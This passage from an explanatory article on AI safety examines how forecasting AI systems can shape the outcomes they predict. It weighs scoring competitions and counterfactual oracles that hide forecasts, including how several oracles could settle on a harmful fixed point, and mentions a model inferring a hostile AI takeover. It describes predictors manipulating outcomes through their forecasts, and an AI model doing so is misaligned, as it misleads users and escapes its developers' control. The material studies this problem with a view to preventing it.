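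The competition can still help if A publishes a forecast and B then makes a private one, knowing what A said. B can forecast the true probability, so A's expected reward is at most zero, and it is zero only if A's forecast matches that probability. In the example with b = 0.5, A would announce 60% instead of 100%. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all earn A the same reward. A would have no reason to announce that a run is certain, but also no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

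It is also unclear how to fit such a competition into the main stage of training a language model, where the model learns from existing text. In the comments on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson agreed that this isn't easy, and doubted that any training on data the forecasts can't affect would reliably produce the right incentives.

### Hiding the forecast

A more direct solution is to grade only forecasts that nobody has read. In this proposal, called a counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally hides a forecast until the event is over, and developers train the program only on those cases. The program then learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the method and its weaknesses.

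The main drawback is that such a forecast gives the event's probability if no forecast is published, while most users want to know how likely the event actually is. In the example with b = 0.5, the event has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, so the program predicts 40%. Once people read that, the probability rises to 50%. The forecast is then wrong by ten percentage points, even though the program worked as its developers intended. Users would have to correct it by working out how they and everyone else would react.

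For a warning, this may not matter much. In the summer of 2014, a forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015 without further intervention. It proved far too high, but it helped trigger the international response that contained the disease. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* counts this as a forecast that interfered with its own outcome. It was also the kind of answer a counterfactual oracle would give, and it was more useful to health officials than a correct forecast of the much lower actual number. But an investor deciding whether to sell shares needs to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast.

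Hiding forecasts also has practical drawbacks. If the device hides 1% of them, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training cases, and the people who asked those 1,000 don't get their answers in time. They may ask again in different words. If the program answers the second question openly, people can act on that forecast, and developers can no longer use the hidden case to learn what would have happened without a forecast.

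The method gives the least protection when there are several predictors. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people still saw the other's. In the example with b = 0.5, if one forecasts 40%, the other forecasts 50%, the first then forecasts 55%, and they agree only at 60%. Hiding the forecasts was supposed to avoid this fixed point, and if there were several, the oracles could settle on a harmful one.

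Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a predictor would probably have to describe a world without powerful AI systems, because ignoring its own forecast isn't enough. Asking the model to predict such a world can mislead it. For example, if people in the imagined world ignore powerful forecasting programs, the model may infer that something has gone badly wrong there, such as a takeover by a hostile AI. Nobody can hide forecasts at random in a world that doesn't exist, so there is no obvious way to train the model on such cases or check its answers. Rubi and Johannes think that a model predicting a world without AI might still produce useful research, but would be a poor guide to policies for delaying AGI.
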